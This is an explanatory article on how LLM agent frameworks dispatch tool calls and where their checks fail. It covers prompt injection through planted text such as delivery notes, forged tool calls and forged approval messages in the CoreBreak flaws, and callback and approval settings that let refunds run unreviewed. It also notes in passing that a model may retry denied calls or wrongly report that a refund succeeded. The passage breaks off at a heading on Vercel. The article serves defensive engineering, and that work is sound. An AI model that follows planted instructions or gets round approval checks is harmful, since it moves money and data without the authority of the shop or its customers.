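# Security of Tool Dispatch in LLM Agent Frameworks

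## How an agent framework turns a model's output into an action

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. Developers often build one on an agent framework, a software library or service that calls the model in a loop, stores the conversation and holds the functions that the model's output can trigger. Examples include LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Much of a framework's security depends on tool dispatch, the step that turns model-generated text into a function call in a running program, with effects on databases, money and mail.

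Suppose an online shop has a support agent with three tools, which are functions the framework can run for the model. `look_up_order` reads an order from the shop's database, `issue_refund` sends money back through the shop's payment account, and `send_email` emails customers from the shop's address. A customer writes that the lamp in order A-1042 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

### One request through the loop

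The framework first assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions (help customers with their orders, refund damaged goods up to 100 dollars), the message history and the tool registry. The message history is the stored sequence of user messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The tool registry lists each tool's name, description and argument format. The argument format is usually a JSON schema, which specifies in machine-readable form which fields a call must contain and the type of each one. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, states that these tool definitions go into the system message, alongside the developer's instructions. The model therefore reads the tool descriptions, and they can influence it like any other text.

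The model then runs once, which is one model turn, and returns an answer for the customer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the first call is to `look_up_order`. The framework runs it, and the result (one lamp, 40 dollars, delivered on Tuesday) joins the history. On the next turn the model returns a second call, shown here in OpenAI's format:

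```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_71",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1042\", \"amount\": 40}"
}
```

The dispatcher, the part of the framework that matches a tool call to a function and runs it, takes over at this point. It looks up the name in the registry, parses the arguments, checks them against the schema and runs the function with those values. A dispatcher can be very small. One sample in OpenAI's guide has a branch for each known tool name and raises an error for any other. Whatever the function returns goes into the history under the same identifier, so that the model can match the result to the call:

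```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_71",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"refunded\", \"amount\": 40}"
}
```

The framework sends the longer history back to the model, which may now call `send_email` to confirm the refund or write a reply. The loop ends when a model turn contains no tool call. If a check fails, the dispatcher can return the error as the result, and the model can change the arguments and try again. Retrying is useful when the model has got a date format wrong, but it also means that any check on refunds has to withstand repeated attempts.

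The schema check only covers the format of a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls reliably match the schema, and recommends that developers always turn it on. With strict mode on, the amount will be a number and the order number will be a string, but the check doesn't verify that order A-1042 belongs to the customer who is asking or that the lamp was really broken.

### The model proposes and the application acts

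A model's tool call is only a proposal, and ordinary code runs the tool. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* states that "the model doesn't directly call the tool". Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* similarly explains that the model returns a structured call and the developer's code runs the function. Amazon Bedrock also has a server-side mode, in which Amazon's own software invokes a function that the developer has registered.

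The refund function needs a key to the shop's payment account. The application holds that key. The model doesn't need to see it, and nobody can trick the model into revealing a key that never appears in its input. But the key works for any call the dispatcher runs, so the dispatcher's process can refund every order the shop has ever taken, even though the customer has no authority to issue refunds. The payment provider receives a valid request with the shop's key and can't see the conversation that led to it. The application therefore has to perform the checks specific to this customer and order before the function runs.

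OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its guide's example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the refund tool should be `submit_refund()`, with no parameters, and the application's code should supply the order number. OpenAI gives this as advice on making tools work well, but it is also a security measure, because an attacker who controls the model's output cannot change an argument that the model does not supply.

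### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's instructions, the customer's messages, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model as text in one context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer of the shop might pose as its manager and tell the agent to refund orders that do not qualify. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read later, such as the delivery note attached to an order. When the agent calls `look_up_order` for an ordinary reason, the result includes the note, and the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. The customer using the agent may be innocent and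 may never see the note.

Simon Willison, a software developer, popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in early 2023. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker's input to a website becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may for this reason never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. An attacker may therefore, in effect, control some of the tool calls that reach a dispatcher.

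### Tools on other people's servers

In the example so far, the shop wrote all three tools itself, but agents can also discover and call tools on separate servers through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the custom connector that every new data source had required. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of its latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

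With MCP, the agent's client sends a `tools/list` request to a server and receives each tool's name, description and schema. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The shop might get order tracking from a courier's server and refunds from the payment provider's. The loop stays the same, but outsiders now write some of the tool descriptions in the model's input, and their code produces some of the results.

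Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which contains the current rules for tools, divides the security work between servers and clients. Servers must validate all tool inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before sending them, and a human should always be able to deny a tool call. In a standard of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client that pays out every refund without asking anyone can still conform to the protocol.

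### The confused deputy

Operating-system designers met a similar problem decades ago in programs that hold wide permissions and act on requests from people who hold narrow ones. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

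Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The support agent has the same problem. Its payment key corresponds to the compiler's permission, and the order number to the file name. A customer can supply someone else's order number through the model, and the agent then acts on that order with the shop's authority. The agent is arguably more exposed than the compiler, because whoever writes a delivery note can supply the order number too.

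Two further details of the story apply to agent frameworks. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the operators added the permission. Similarly, a refund function written for the shop's own staff, who check the order before they press the button, can be sound until a developer registers it as a tool. The obvious repairs also worked poorly. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but users had legitimate reasons to write to other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The operating system's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

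Hardy's answer was the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder had defined it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user with no ticket for the billing file cannot pass that file to the compiler. In the shop, the application would create a reference to order A-1042 when its owner logs in, and the refund tool would accept only such references. The parameterless `submit_refund()` comes close to this, provided the code that fills in the order has checked who the customer is.

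### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The refund tool needs a payment key that can return money to the card that paid, up to the shop's 100-dollar limit, but not one that can send money to new accounts. An agent that only answers questions about delivery times should have no refund tool at all. Least privilege limits the damage but still allows misuse within those limits, since a key capped at 100 dollars per refund can be used to issue any number of wrong 99-dollar refunds.

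Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. So the shop's check should run again when the framework retries a refund after a crash, and a manager's approval of one refund should not cover the next.

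They also concluded that the designer must find a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This requirement is harder to meet, and it is the one agents have the most trouble with. The dispatcher needs provenance, which is reliable knowledge of who or what produced a piece of data, and the tool call shown above includes none. The same fields and values could result from the customer's complaint or from a planted note.

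The check should also follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted. If the shop lists the refunds it allows and forgets a case, a customer complains and someone fixes the list. The same oversight in a list of forbidden refunds would let the money go out, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an even older document, addresses where the check should sit. It reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing computers among people with different security clearances. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access to the machine, and a hostile customer in a chat window is in the same position. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data or a program against a list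 of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For the refund tool, the natural candidate is a policy check, a rule enforced by ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call. The dispatcher could refuse any refund over 100 dollars, which would qualify as long as nothing the model writes can alter the limit and no other route leads to the refund function. Stating the limit in the agent's instructions is not enough, since other text in the model's input may override it. The requirement that the check be small enough to test completely counts against using a second language model as the judge. Anderson held that GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large for anyone to test completely, and a language model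 has billions of parameters. A model that screens refunds may catch many improper ones, but it cannot give the assurance that the panel had in mind.

As Anderson stated, a reference monitor also requires the system to have already identified every user. When the compiler tried to open the billing file, Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's rights, and the compiler had the rights it needed. Similarly, a policy check on whether the shop may refund order A-1042 will always pass, however small and tamper-proof the code is, because the shop may refund anything. A useful check would test whether this customer may have this refund.

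### What a dispatcher has to establish

Before `issue_refund` runs, the dispatcher, or code that it calls, needs answers to five questions.

- Who made this call? A message in the right format may be the model's output from the current turn, or it may be something that a user or another program wrote into the history.
- Which tool does it mean? In Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and the client has to tell them apart.
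- Are the arguments safe? An order number that satisfies the schema may belong to another customer, and a string that satisfies it may still do harm if the function uses it as a file path or a database query.
- Did anyone approve it? The approval has to come from a person or rule entitled to give it, and has to cover this amount and this order. A sentence in the history stating that the manager agreed is only more text.
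- Whose authority does it use? The customer may claim a refund on one order, and the shop's key can refund them all.

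## How popular frameworks choose, check and run tools

The shop's agent runs in a loop, and the model picks the tool at each step. Frameworks also let developers lay out the steps as a graph, pass a task between agents, or have the model write code that calls the tools. These designs differ in how much the developer decides in advance, and therefore in how much an attacker gains by controlling the model's output.

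### Four forms of routing

In a single loop, the developer sets the tools, the functions behind them and the instructions. The model decides which tool to call, with which arguments, in what order and when to stop. The loop does not require the shop's agent to look up an order before refunding it. If a planted note leads the model to call `issue_refund` without that lookup, the dispatcher receives an ordinary call to a registered tool.

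In a graph-based framework such as LangGraph, the developer writes the steps as nodes and joins them with edges that determine which step can follow which. The shop could put an eligibility check, written in ordinary code, between the lookup and the refund, and leave no edge that goes around it. The model would still write text and arguments inside the nodes that call it, but it could not skip the check. However, if a branch in the graph depends on a field called `eligible` that the model filled in, the model still controls the route.

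Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has ready-made components for simple arrangements of agents. A sequential agent runs its sub-agents in order, a loop agent repeats them, and a parallel agent runs them at the same time. According to Google's *Resume stopped agents*, a sequential agent finds the next sub-agent by reading its saved position, so the model does not determine the order.

A handoff transfers a task and control over it from one agent to another. The developer chooses the agents and the tools each one has, and the model usually decides whether to transfer the task and to which agent. The shop might have a reception agent with no payment tool and a refund agent that has one. Ordinary code can also make the transfer. Google's *Function tools* shows that a tool in ADK can name the next agent through its context object.

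Developers can instead register one agent as a tool of another. The outer agent calls the inner one like any function, gets an answer and keeps control. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives a refund agent as one example. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the inner agent receives a single string by default, so a refund agent would receive the customer's request only as the outer agent's model had worded it. Developers can define structured fields instead.

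With model-written code, the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and a runtime executes it. OpenAI now lets its models compose tool calls in JavaScript. The developer chooses the functions the program can call and the sandbox it runs in, an isolated environment meant to keep code from reaching the host machine. The model decides everything inside the program, including loops, conditions and how one tool's result becomes another tool's argument. A single model turn could therefore issue fifty refunds, so a check that runs once per turn is too coarse. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a finer check, in which a person approves a call before the model's code can invoke the tool.

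Applications often mix these forms. A node in a graph can contain a whole loop, and an agent in that loop can hand its task to another agent.

### The frameworks compared

LangChain is a library for building agents, and LangGraph is the layer beneath it that runs them and saves their state. OpenAI publishes the Agents SDK, and Google publishes ADK. Microsoft Agent Framework succeeds Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Strands Agents is an open-source kit from AWS, which also sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of hosted services for running agents.

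| | LangChain and LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Google ADK | Microsoft Agent Framework | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does a function become visible to the model? | The developer adds it to the agent's tools | A decorator builds the tool from the function | ADK wraps any function in the tool list | The developer passes it to the agent as a tool | The developer lists functions, modules or file paths |
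| How does a name find its function? | By tool name, which approval rules also use | By function name or the developer's override | By tool name | By function name, in the client that invokes functions | By name in the tool registry |
| What does validation cover? | Types in a Pydantic model, but not a reviewer's edits to tools with a raw JSON schema | Types, and any limits the developer sets on values | Missing arguments in Python; in TypeScript, only tools with a Zod schema | Arguments, before Python middleware receives them | Types in the function's signature |
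| Where can developer code intercept a call? | Tool-call middleware | Tool guardrails and approval settings | `before_tool_callback` | Function-calling middleware | Hooks and interventions |
| How does a run pause and resume? | Through a checkpointer and a thread ID | Through a `RunState` that the application stores | Through logged events and an invocation ID | The run ends with a request, and a new run carries the answer | Through an interrupt ID, with a session manager to keep state |
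| What are the defaults? | Tools outside the approval list run without review | No approval; the model receives tool errors | No confirmation; resuming is off | No middleware until the developer adds it | Calls proceed; no automatic loading from the tools directory |

In LangChain, the Agents SDK, ADK and Strands, a tool runs without human approval unless the developer requires it. This default suits `look_up_order` but not `issue_refund`, and it is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless explicitly permitted. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to configure approval, the agent still works, and ordinary use won't reveal the omission.

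Many applications still use Microsoft's older projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. In Semantic Kernel, developers mark functions and group them into plugins, and filters can run before and after each function call. AutoGen organised work as a conversation between agents, and in one common arrangement, one agent wrote code and another ran it.

CrewAI, an independent framework, groups agents into crews that carry out tasks in a fixed order or as delegated by a manager agent. In its 2025 releases, a developer made a tool by decorating a function or extending a base class, and could describe the arguments with a Pydantic model. A hook could block a tool call before it ran. CrewAI's Flows, which link steps through code, could save their state. Unlike the approvals in the table, the human-input option on a task applied to the agent's answer, so by the time a person reviewed it, a refund made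 during the task, for example, had already gone out.

### From a function to a tool

The Agents SDK takes a tool's name from the Python function, its description from the docstring (the explanatory text at the top of a function), and its argument schema from the function's parameters. ADK does much the same for any function in an agent's tool list and doesn't require a decorator. As a result, a docstring that a programmer wrote for colleagues goes into the model's input and affects when the model calls the function.

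Strands accepts tools in more forms, including file paths and whole Python modules. According to the Strands Agents reference page *strands.event_loop.event_loop*, an agent can use all tools unless it is given a list, which restricts it to the tools listed. An optional setting, off by default, makes Strands watch a `./tools/` directory and reload its contents automatically, so anyone who can write to that directory can add a function to a running agent.

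All these frameworks use a text string to connect the model's proposed call to a function. The string can differ from the function's name in the source code. An example in OpenAI's documentation registers the Python function `read_file` as `fetch_data`. Someone investigating an incident would have to know about this override to find the code that ran.

LangChain's approval middleware also identifies tools by name. The developer supplies a mapping from tool names to approval settings, and the middleware pauses calls to any tool listed there. If the shop renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order` but forgets to update the mapping, the new name matches no entry and refunds go out without review. In the Agents SDK, the approval setting belongs to the tool, so renaming the tool doesn't affect it.

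Developers can also change the list of available tools while the agent runs. The Agents SDK has an `is_enabled` setting that hides a tool from the model based on the user's permissions or other conditions. The shop could hide the refund tool from visitors who have not logged in. That reduces the chance that the model will propose a bad call, but the refund function should still check the customer, because its safety shouldn't depend on being hidden from the model.

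### What the argument checks cover

Most of these frameworks rely on Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. With the Agents SDK, a developer can also limit values, such as by setting a range for a number or a pattern for a string. Such a limit is a small policy check that takes one line of code. If the shop declares that `amount` cannot exceed 100, the framework rejects a refund of 4,000 dollars whatever the model has read.

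A developer can easily lose this protection by building a tool by hand in the Agents SDK, because the handler then receives the arguments as a JSON string. OpenAI's example includes code to parse that string with Pydantic, but a handler that only decodes the JSON accepts any types and any extra fields.

How ADK checks arguments depends on the programming language. In Python, if the model leaves out a required argument, ADK returns an error and the model can correct the call. In TypeScript, ADK checks arguments only if the developer wrote the schema with Zod, a validation library. Google's *Class FunctionTool* warns that a plain schema "is not a runtime guard". ADK shows the schema to the model but passes whatever the model produces to the function, including wrong types and extra fields. With Zod, the handling of undeclared fields depends on the kind of object schema. An ordinary one drops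 them, a strict one rejects the call, and a pass-through one forwards them to the function.

A developer could easily miss this in testing. The model receives the schema either way and usually follows it, so the checked and unchecked tools behave alike until the model's output is malformed or an attacker has influenced it.

Type checks also can't establish that an order belongs to the customer. To check that, the function needs information that doesn't come from the model, and several frameworks provide a way to pass it in. In ADK, a function can declare a parameter of type `ToolContext`, which the framework fills in just before the function runs and leaves out of the schema given to the model. Google's example reads the user's ID from it. Functions in the Agents SDK can receive a similar context object, and an example from Microsoft uses middleware to add the name of the customer organisation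 to each call. The shop's refund function could use such context to check that the logged-in customer owns order A-1042. This check relies on the login code to set the correct ID, but the model can't change the ID by writing a different argument.

### Where developer code can intercept a call

Every framework in the table lets developers run their own code after the model proposes a tool call and before the function runs. This code, which may be called middleware, a callback or a hook, receives the tool's name and arguments and can allow, change or stop the call. Its form affects how easily a developer can make a mistake in it.

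LangChain's tool-call middleware receives the request and a handler, and the tool runs only if the middleware calls the handler. Microsoft uses the same pattern. Its *Agent middleware* explains that the middleware can inspect or change the arguments and the result, and can end the whole loop by setting a flag called `Terminate`. In the .NET version, this works only for agents built on the function-invoking chat client, so a developer who switches to another kind of agent needs to confirm that the checks still run.

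ADK uses the return value of `before_tool_callback` to decide whether to run a tool. If the callback returns `None`, the tool runs. If it returns a dictionary, ADK skips the tool and gives the dictionary to the model as the result. A callback that detects a bad refund and logs a warning but returns nothing therefore lets the refund go through, because a Python function with no return statement returns `None`.

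According to Google's *Types of Callbacks*, when ADK is given a list of callbacks, it stops at the first one that returns a non-empty value and skips the rest. An empty dictionary from a single callback blocks the tool, but in a list, ADK continues to the next callback and uses its return value instead. If that value is `None`, the tool runs. A refusal should therefore always contain something, such as an error message.

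The Agents SDK has automatic checks called guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop's reception agent hands a case to the refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent doesn't run. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Tool guardrails do this by running each time the model calls the function they belong to. Input guardrails can also run in parallel with the main agent to save time, so the agent may already be working when the check fails.

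Strands originally had hooks that cancelled a call by changing a property of an event. It now also has "interventions", in which the developer's code returns a named decision. `Deny` blocks the call, `Guide` returns it to the model with feedback, `Transform` rewrites the arguments and `Confirm` waits for a person. `Proceed` lets the call continue, and is the default for any method the developer has not written. Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the Interventions feature of Strands Agents*, tested interventions in July with version 1.46.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

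Kamino gave an agent a tool for deleting files and an intervention that denied every use of it. The agent listed the files and tried to delete two of them. Strands blocked both calls, and the model told the user that it lacked permission. In another test, the intervention rejected an email without a signature, and the model then called the same tool again. `Deny` blocks only the current call, so the model can still make another. Kamino recommends counting attempts when using `Guide`, because a model that ignores the feedback could otherwise repeat the same call indefinitely.

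Kamino also registered two handlers, the first to deny deletions and the second to log every tool call. The log included the call that listed the files but neither attempt to delete them, because Strands stops evaluating handlers after a denial. An audit log placed after the authorisation check will therefore omit denied calls, which are the ones an investigator wants to see. Developers can put the logger first, but it will then record arguments that a later handler may rewrite.

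A handler can fail, for instance when the authorisation service it depends on goes offline. By default, Strands raises the error and the whole agent call fails. A developer can instead treat the error as a denial or, more dangerously, carry on as though the handler had approved. Carrying on may be reasonable for a logger, but a failed authorisation check should block the call. Otherwise, an attacker who can disrupt the service can switch off the check. The same hooks can enforce wider policies, such as a daily limit on refunds.

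### Pausing for a person and resuming

An approval may take a minute or several days. Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* gives the example of an invoice dispute in which the agent pauses until the vendor replies. A server can't keep a program waiting that long, so the framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that it can use to resume the run.

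LangGraph's approvals require a checkpointer, which saves the run's state to storage, and a thread ID that links the state to a conversation. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing the state in a database in production and keeping it in memory only for tests. The reviewer can approve, edit, reject or respond to the call. The `respond` option is for tools that ask a person a question, and the model receives the reviewer's words as a successful result. If a manager uses it to answer a refund call with "no, don't refund this", the function doesn't run, but the model may still tell the customer that the refund succeeded.

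By default, LangChain pauses once per model turn and lists every call that needs review, and the reviewer must return decisions in the same order. Since version 1.4.6, it can instead pause separately for each call and match each decision to its call by ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

A developer can also set a condition for review, such as a refund above 50 dollars. LangChain evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If it no longer holds, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop requires review only at night. If a refund pauses at 11 p.m. and the manager rejects it at 9 the next morning, the refund still goes through because it is now daytime. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result for the same call, so it cannot depend on the time or anything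 else that may change during the pause.

The Agents SDK leaves storage to the application. A run that needs approval returns a `RunState`, which the developer can turn into text, store in a database and load later. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* states that an approval normally applies to one call ID, so approving the refund for A-1042 does not approve the next refund. Setting `always_approve=True` removes that limit for future calls, which is sensible for a weather tool but not for payments.

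In Microsoft Agent Framework, the run ends with a request for input instead of an answer. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* says the caller is responsible for getting the decision and passing it back in a new run. Strands similarly stops with the reason `interrupt` and continues when the application supplies a response with the interrupt's ID. If the application keeps nothing in memory between requests, Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* advises adding a session manager to save the state.

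ADK's confirmation feature is still experimental. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* shows how an application can send a decision over the network in a message with the role "user". The message must contain the ID of the confirmation request and a fixed function name. ADK uses these fields to match the message to the request, but they don't identify the person answering. The application therefore has to control who can send such messages. Researchers have shown that some frameworks accepted forged ones.

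Google's TypeScript sample for reimbursements has a similar gap. According to its description, amounts above 1,000 dollars need a manager's approval. Once someone confirms the payment, the function reports that a manager approved it, but the sample doesn't check whether that person is a manager. A sample can leave out this check, but a developer who copies it has to add it.

Resuming can also run a tool twice. If the developer turns the feature on, ADK can resume a workflow after a crash by restoring the results of completed tools from its event log and running the unfinished one again. If the payment provider sent the refund but the server lost power before ADK logged the result, the second attempt pays the customer again. Google warns that tools run "at least once" and advises developers to detect duplicates in tools such as purchases. LangChain's newer mode has a related problem. If a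 reviewer submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their requests still appear pending, and answering those requests again reruns the tools. The shop's refund function could guard against both problems by refusing a second refund for the same item.

The code may also change during a long pause. A run approved on Monday may resume on Thursday, after the developers have changed what the tool does. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved run so that the application can load the run with matching code. Google does not support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it.

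### How tools from MCP servers join the registry

The framework adds the tool descriptions from a Model Context Protocol server to the agent's own list, so the model receives one list in which a courier's tracking tool looks much like a function the shop wrote. After the model picks a tool, the next steps depend on who operates the connection.

With a local MCP connection, the developer's process sends the call to the server, even if that server is on another company's machine, so the framework can pause or refuse the call. With a hosted connection, the model provider's systems contact the server. The Agents SDK has approval settings for both. For a hosted connection, a developer can require approval for every call and can supply code that decides automatically. They can also turn approval off for servers they trust, but this means trusting the server's operator with future changes as well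 as the current tools.

Microsoft lists local MCP tools as available with every model provider it supports, while hosted ones work only with some. Switching an agent to another provider may therefore change which machines handle its tool calls.

The list can also grow while the agent runs. OpenAI's *Using tools* explains that, with tool search, the API can hold back function definitions until the model requests them. This saves space in the model's input when an agent has hundreds of tools, but a security reviewer who reads only the tools in the first request would miss some of what the agent can do.

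### When the provider runs the tool

Cloud providers increasingly run the dispatcher themselves. Since February 2026, developers using Amazon Bedrock have been able to name an AgentCore Gateway, a service that offers a collection of tools, in a request to the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026), Bedrock then discovers the gateway's tools, presents them to the model, runs the ones it selects and adds the results to its input, within a single API call. OpenAI likewise runs web search, file search and its code interpreter on its own servers.

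This arrangement has security advantages. The developer doesn't have to write a dispatcher, so can't introduce bugs in one, and code that the model writes can run in the provider's sandbox, away from the shop's server and its keys. But the whole loop now runs between the shop's request and the provider's response, so a hook in the shop's own process can't stop a refund that Bedrock has already run, although the shop sees the results as they stream back.

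Controls have to be applied wherever the dispatcher runs. For Bedrock, AWS directs customers to the gateway's configuration and to IAM, its permissions system. With OpenAI's shell tool, developers can require approval for each command when the tool runs on their own machine. When it runs in OpenAI's container, OpenAI tells developers not to set the approval options. They can instead disable network access or restrict it to a list of permitted domains, and can supply secrets that work only for particular domains. These measures limit what a command can reach, but no person reviews the command before it runs.

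Agents that combine function tools with hosted tools need particular care. OpenAI's tool guardrails apply to function tools, so a developer who replaces a function tool with a hosted equivalent loses the guardrail. Microsoft says its approval feature covers function tools, hosted tools and MCP calls, but also says that the function-invoking chat client handles approval and that the feature works with providers whose client runs tools locally. A developer who relies on it for a hosted tool should test whether it pauses before the tool acts or only before the model receives the result.

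Server-side execution also does not solve the confused deputy problem, because an IAM permission for the shop's application covers every customer who talks to the agent. The function behind the gateway still needs to get the customer's identity from a source other than the arguments the model supplies.

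## Tool calls and approvals accepted without proof of origin

In the shop's ordinary loop, a tool call arrives as the output of a model turn. But the message history also contains earlier tool calls, and an application may load that history from a database, a queue or a customer's browser. If the dispatcher runs data in the format of a tool call without verifying that a model turn produced it, anyone who can write that data can run the tool. Approvals can fail in the same way, when a framework acts on a message in the format of a manager's consent without verifying what the manager consented to.

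The data format encourages this mistake. AWS's *HarnessContentBlock*, a reference page for a hosted agent service, defines a `toolUse` block as "A tool use request from the model". But AWS's *invoke_harness* shows that callers of the same service supply the messages themselves, label each one as the user's or the assistant's, and can include `toolUse` blocks. Such a block usually comes from the model, but nothing in it proves that. The identifier `call_71` in the shop's refund call doesn't prove it either, because it only matches a result to a call, and whoever writes the message can also write the identifier.

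### Why controls on the model do not help

In prompt injection, the model reads the attacker's text and proposes the harmful call itself. The attack can fail if the model ignores the planted note or a filter catches it, and clear instructions about refunds make failure slightly more likely.

A forged call reaches the function without passing through the model. The developer's instructions therefore have no effect, the model has no opportunity to refuse, and filters on its input or output have nothing to examine. Even excellent results from testing how often a model refuses improper refunds don't apply to such a call. Because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model, they can choose the exact tool and arguments, and the outcome doesn't vary between attempts.

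Policy checks at the dispatcher can still stop some forged calls if those calls have to pass through them. The shop's 100-dollar limit blocks forged refunds above that amount but allows one of 40 dollars, because the limit doesn't depend on who made the call. Proof that the model made a call doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the calls a misled model makes really do come from the model.

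### CoreBreak

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of these flaws under the name CoreBreak at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. The flaws affected products from AWS, Google and Vercel, and have four CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a commentary on the findings, criticized headlines for mostly ignoring what an attacker needed beforehand, which differs a great deal between products.

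### A caller's own tool call in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The AgentCore harness is an agent loop that AWS hosts. A developer configures its model and tools, and an application sends it messages through the `InvokeHarness` operation. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that when the most recent message in a request contained a tool-use block, the loop could dispatch the named tool directly, without checking whether the block came from the model or the caller.

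The attacker had to be an authenticated user of the harness. How many people qualify depends on the application. If the shop's server is the only caller and passes on each customer's message as plain text, a customer can't supply a tool-use block. If the server forwards structured messages from the browser, or if customers call the harness with their own login tokens, every customer with an account is a possible attacker. Such a customer may be allowed to ask the agent for a refund without being authorized to issue one.

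AWS notes that the flaw reached only the tools configured on a given harness, and that a harness with no tools could not run any. However, its guide to the harness's tools states that every session has a shell tool and a file tool unless the developer restricts them.

Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which keeps a shell command from reaching other customers' sessions. But AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside the machine can obtain the credentials of the execution role, the set of AWS permissions the agent works under. If that role can read the shop's customer files, the virtual machine doesn't protect them.

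By July 31, AWS had changed its servers to reject requests whose final message contains a tool-use block from the caller, before they reach the agent loop. Customers did not have to do anything. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the check applies no matter which tool the block names. It does not cover AgentCore Runtime, the underlying service on which developers host their own agent code. The developer's code there has to verify that the prompt is a string and reject or remove tool-use blocks before passing input to a framework.

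### Forged confirmations in Google's Agent Development Kit

The second case concerns ADK's confirmation feature, in which the application sends a person's decision back as a message. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists three things that ADK failed to check when it processed a confirmation:

- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running;
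- whether the tool required confirmation at all;
- whether the arguments in the confirmation matched the original tool call in the session history.

An attacker could forge a confirmation to run tools that nobody had authorised. For the shop, the most troubling gap is probably that ADK did not compare the arguments to check that the refund it was about to run was the one the manager had seen. The check on the agent limits a confirmation to tools that the developer gave that agent. Without the check on whether a tool needs confirmation, the approval mechanism could run tools that don't require approval.

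The attacker had to be able to change events in the session history or add new ones. Whether an outsider can do this depends on how the developer stores sessions and who can send events to them. If only the shop's own code can write to the history, an attacker first has to break into the application or its storage. An attacker may need much less access if several services share that storage, or if the application accepts events from customers' browsers without checking them.

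Google corrected the checks in version 2.5.0 of ADK for Python, according to *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. OSV lists affected releases back to 0.1.0, although Google didn't introduce confirmations in Python until version 1.14.0. OSV probably includes the earlier releases because the record has no starting version. The entry covers only the Python kit, but the confirmation feature also exists for TypeScript and Go.

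The flaw also affects old audit records. If someone else could have altered the history, an approval stored under a release before 2.5.0 does not by itself prove that the approved call was the one that ran. Even after the upgrade, ADK's comparison depends on a genuine record of the original call, so applications have to control who can write to the history as well as who can answer a request.

### Unauthorised processes in two Vercel packages

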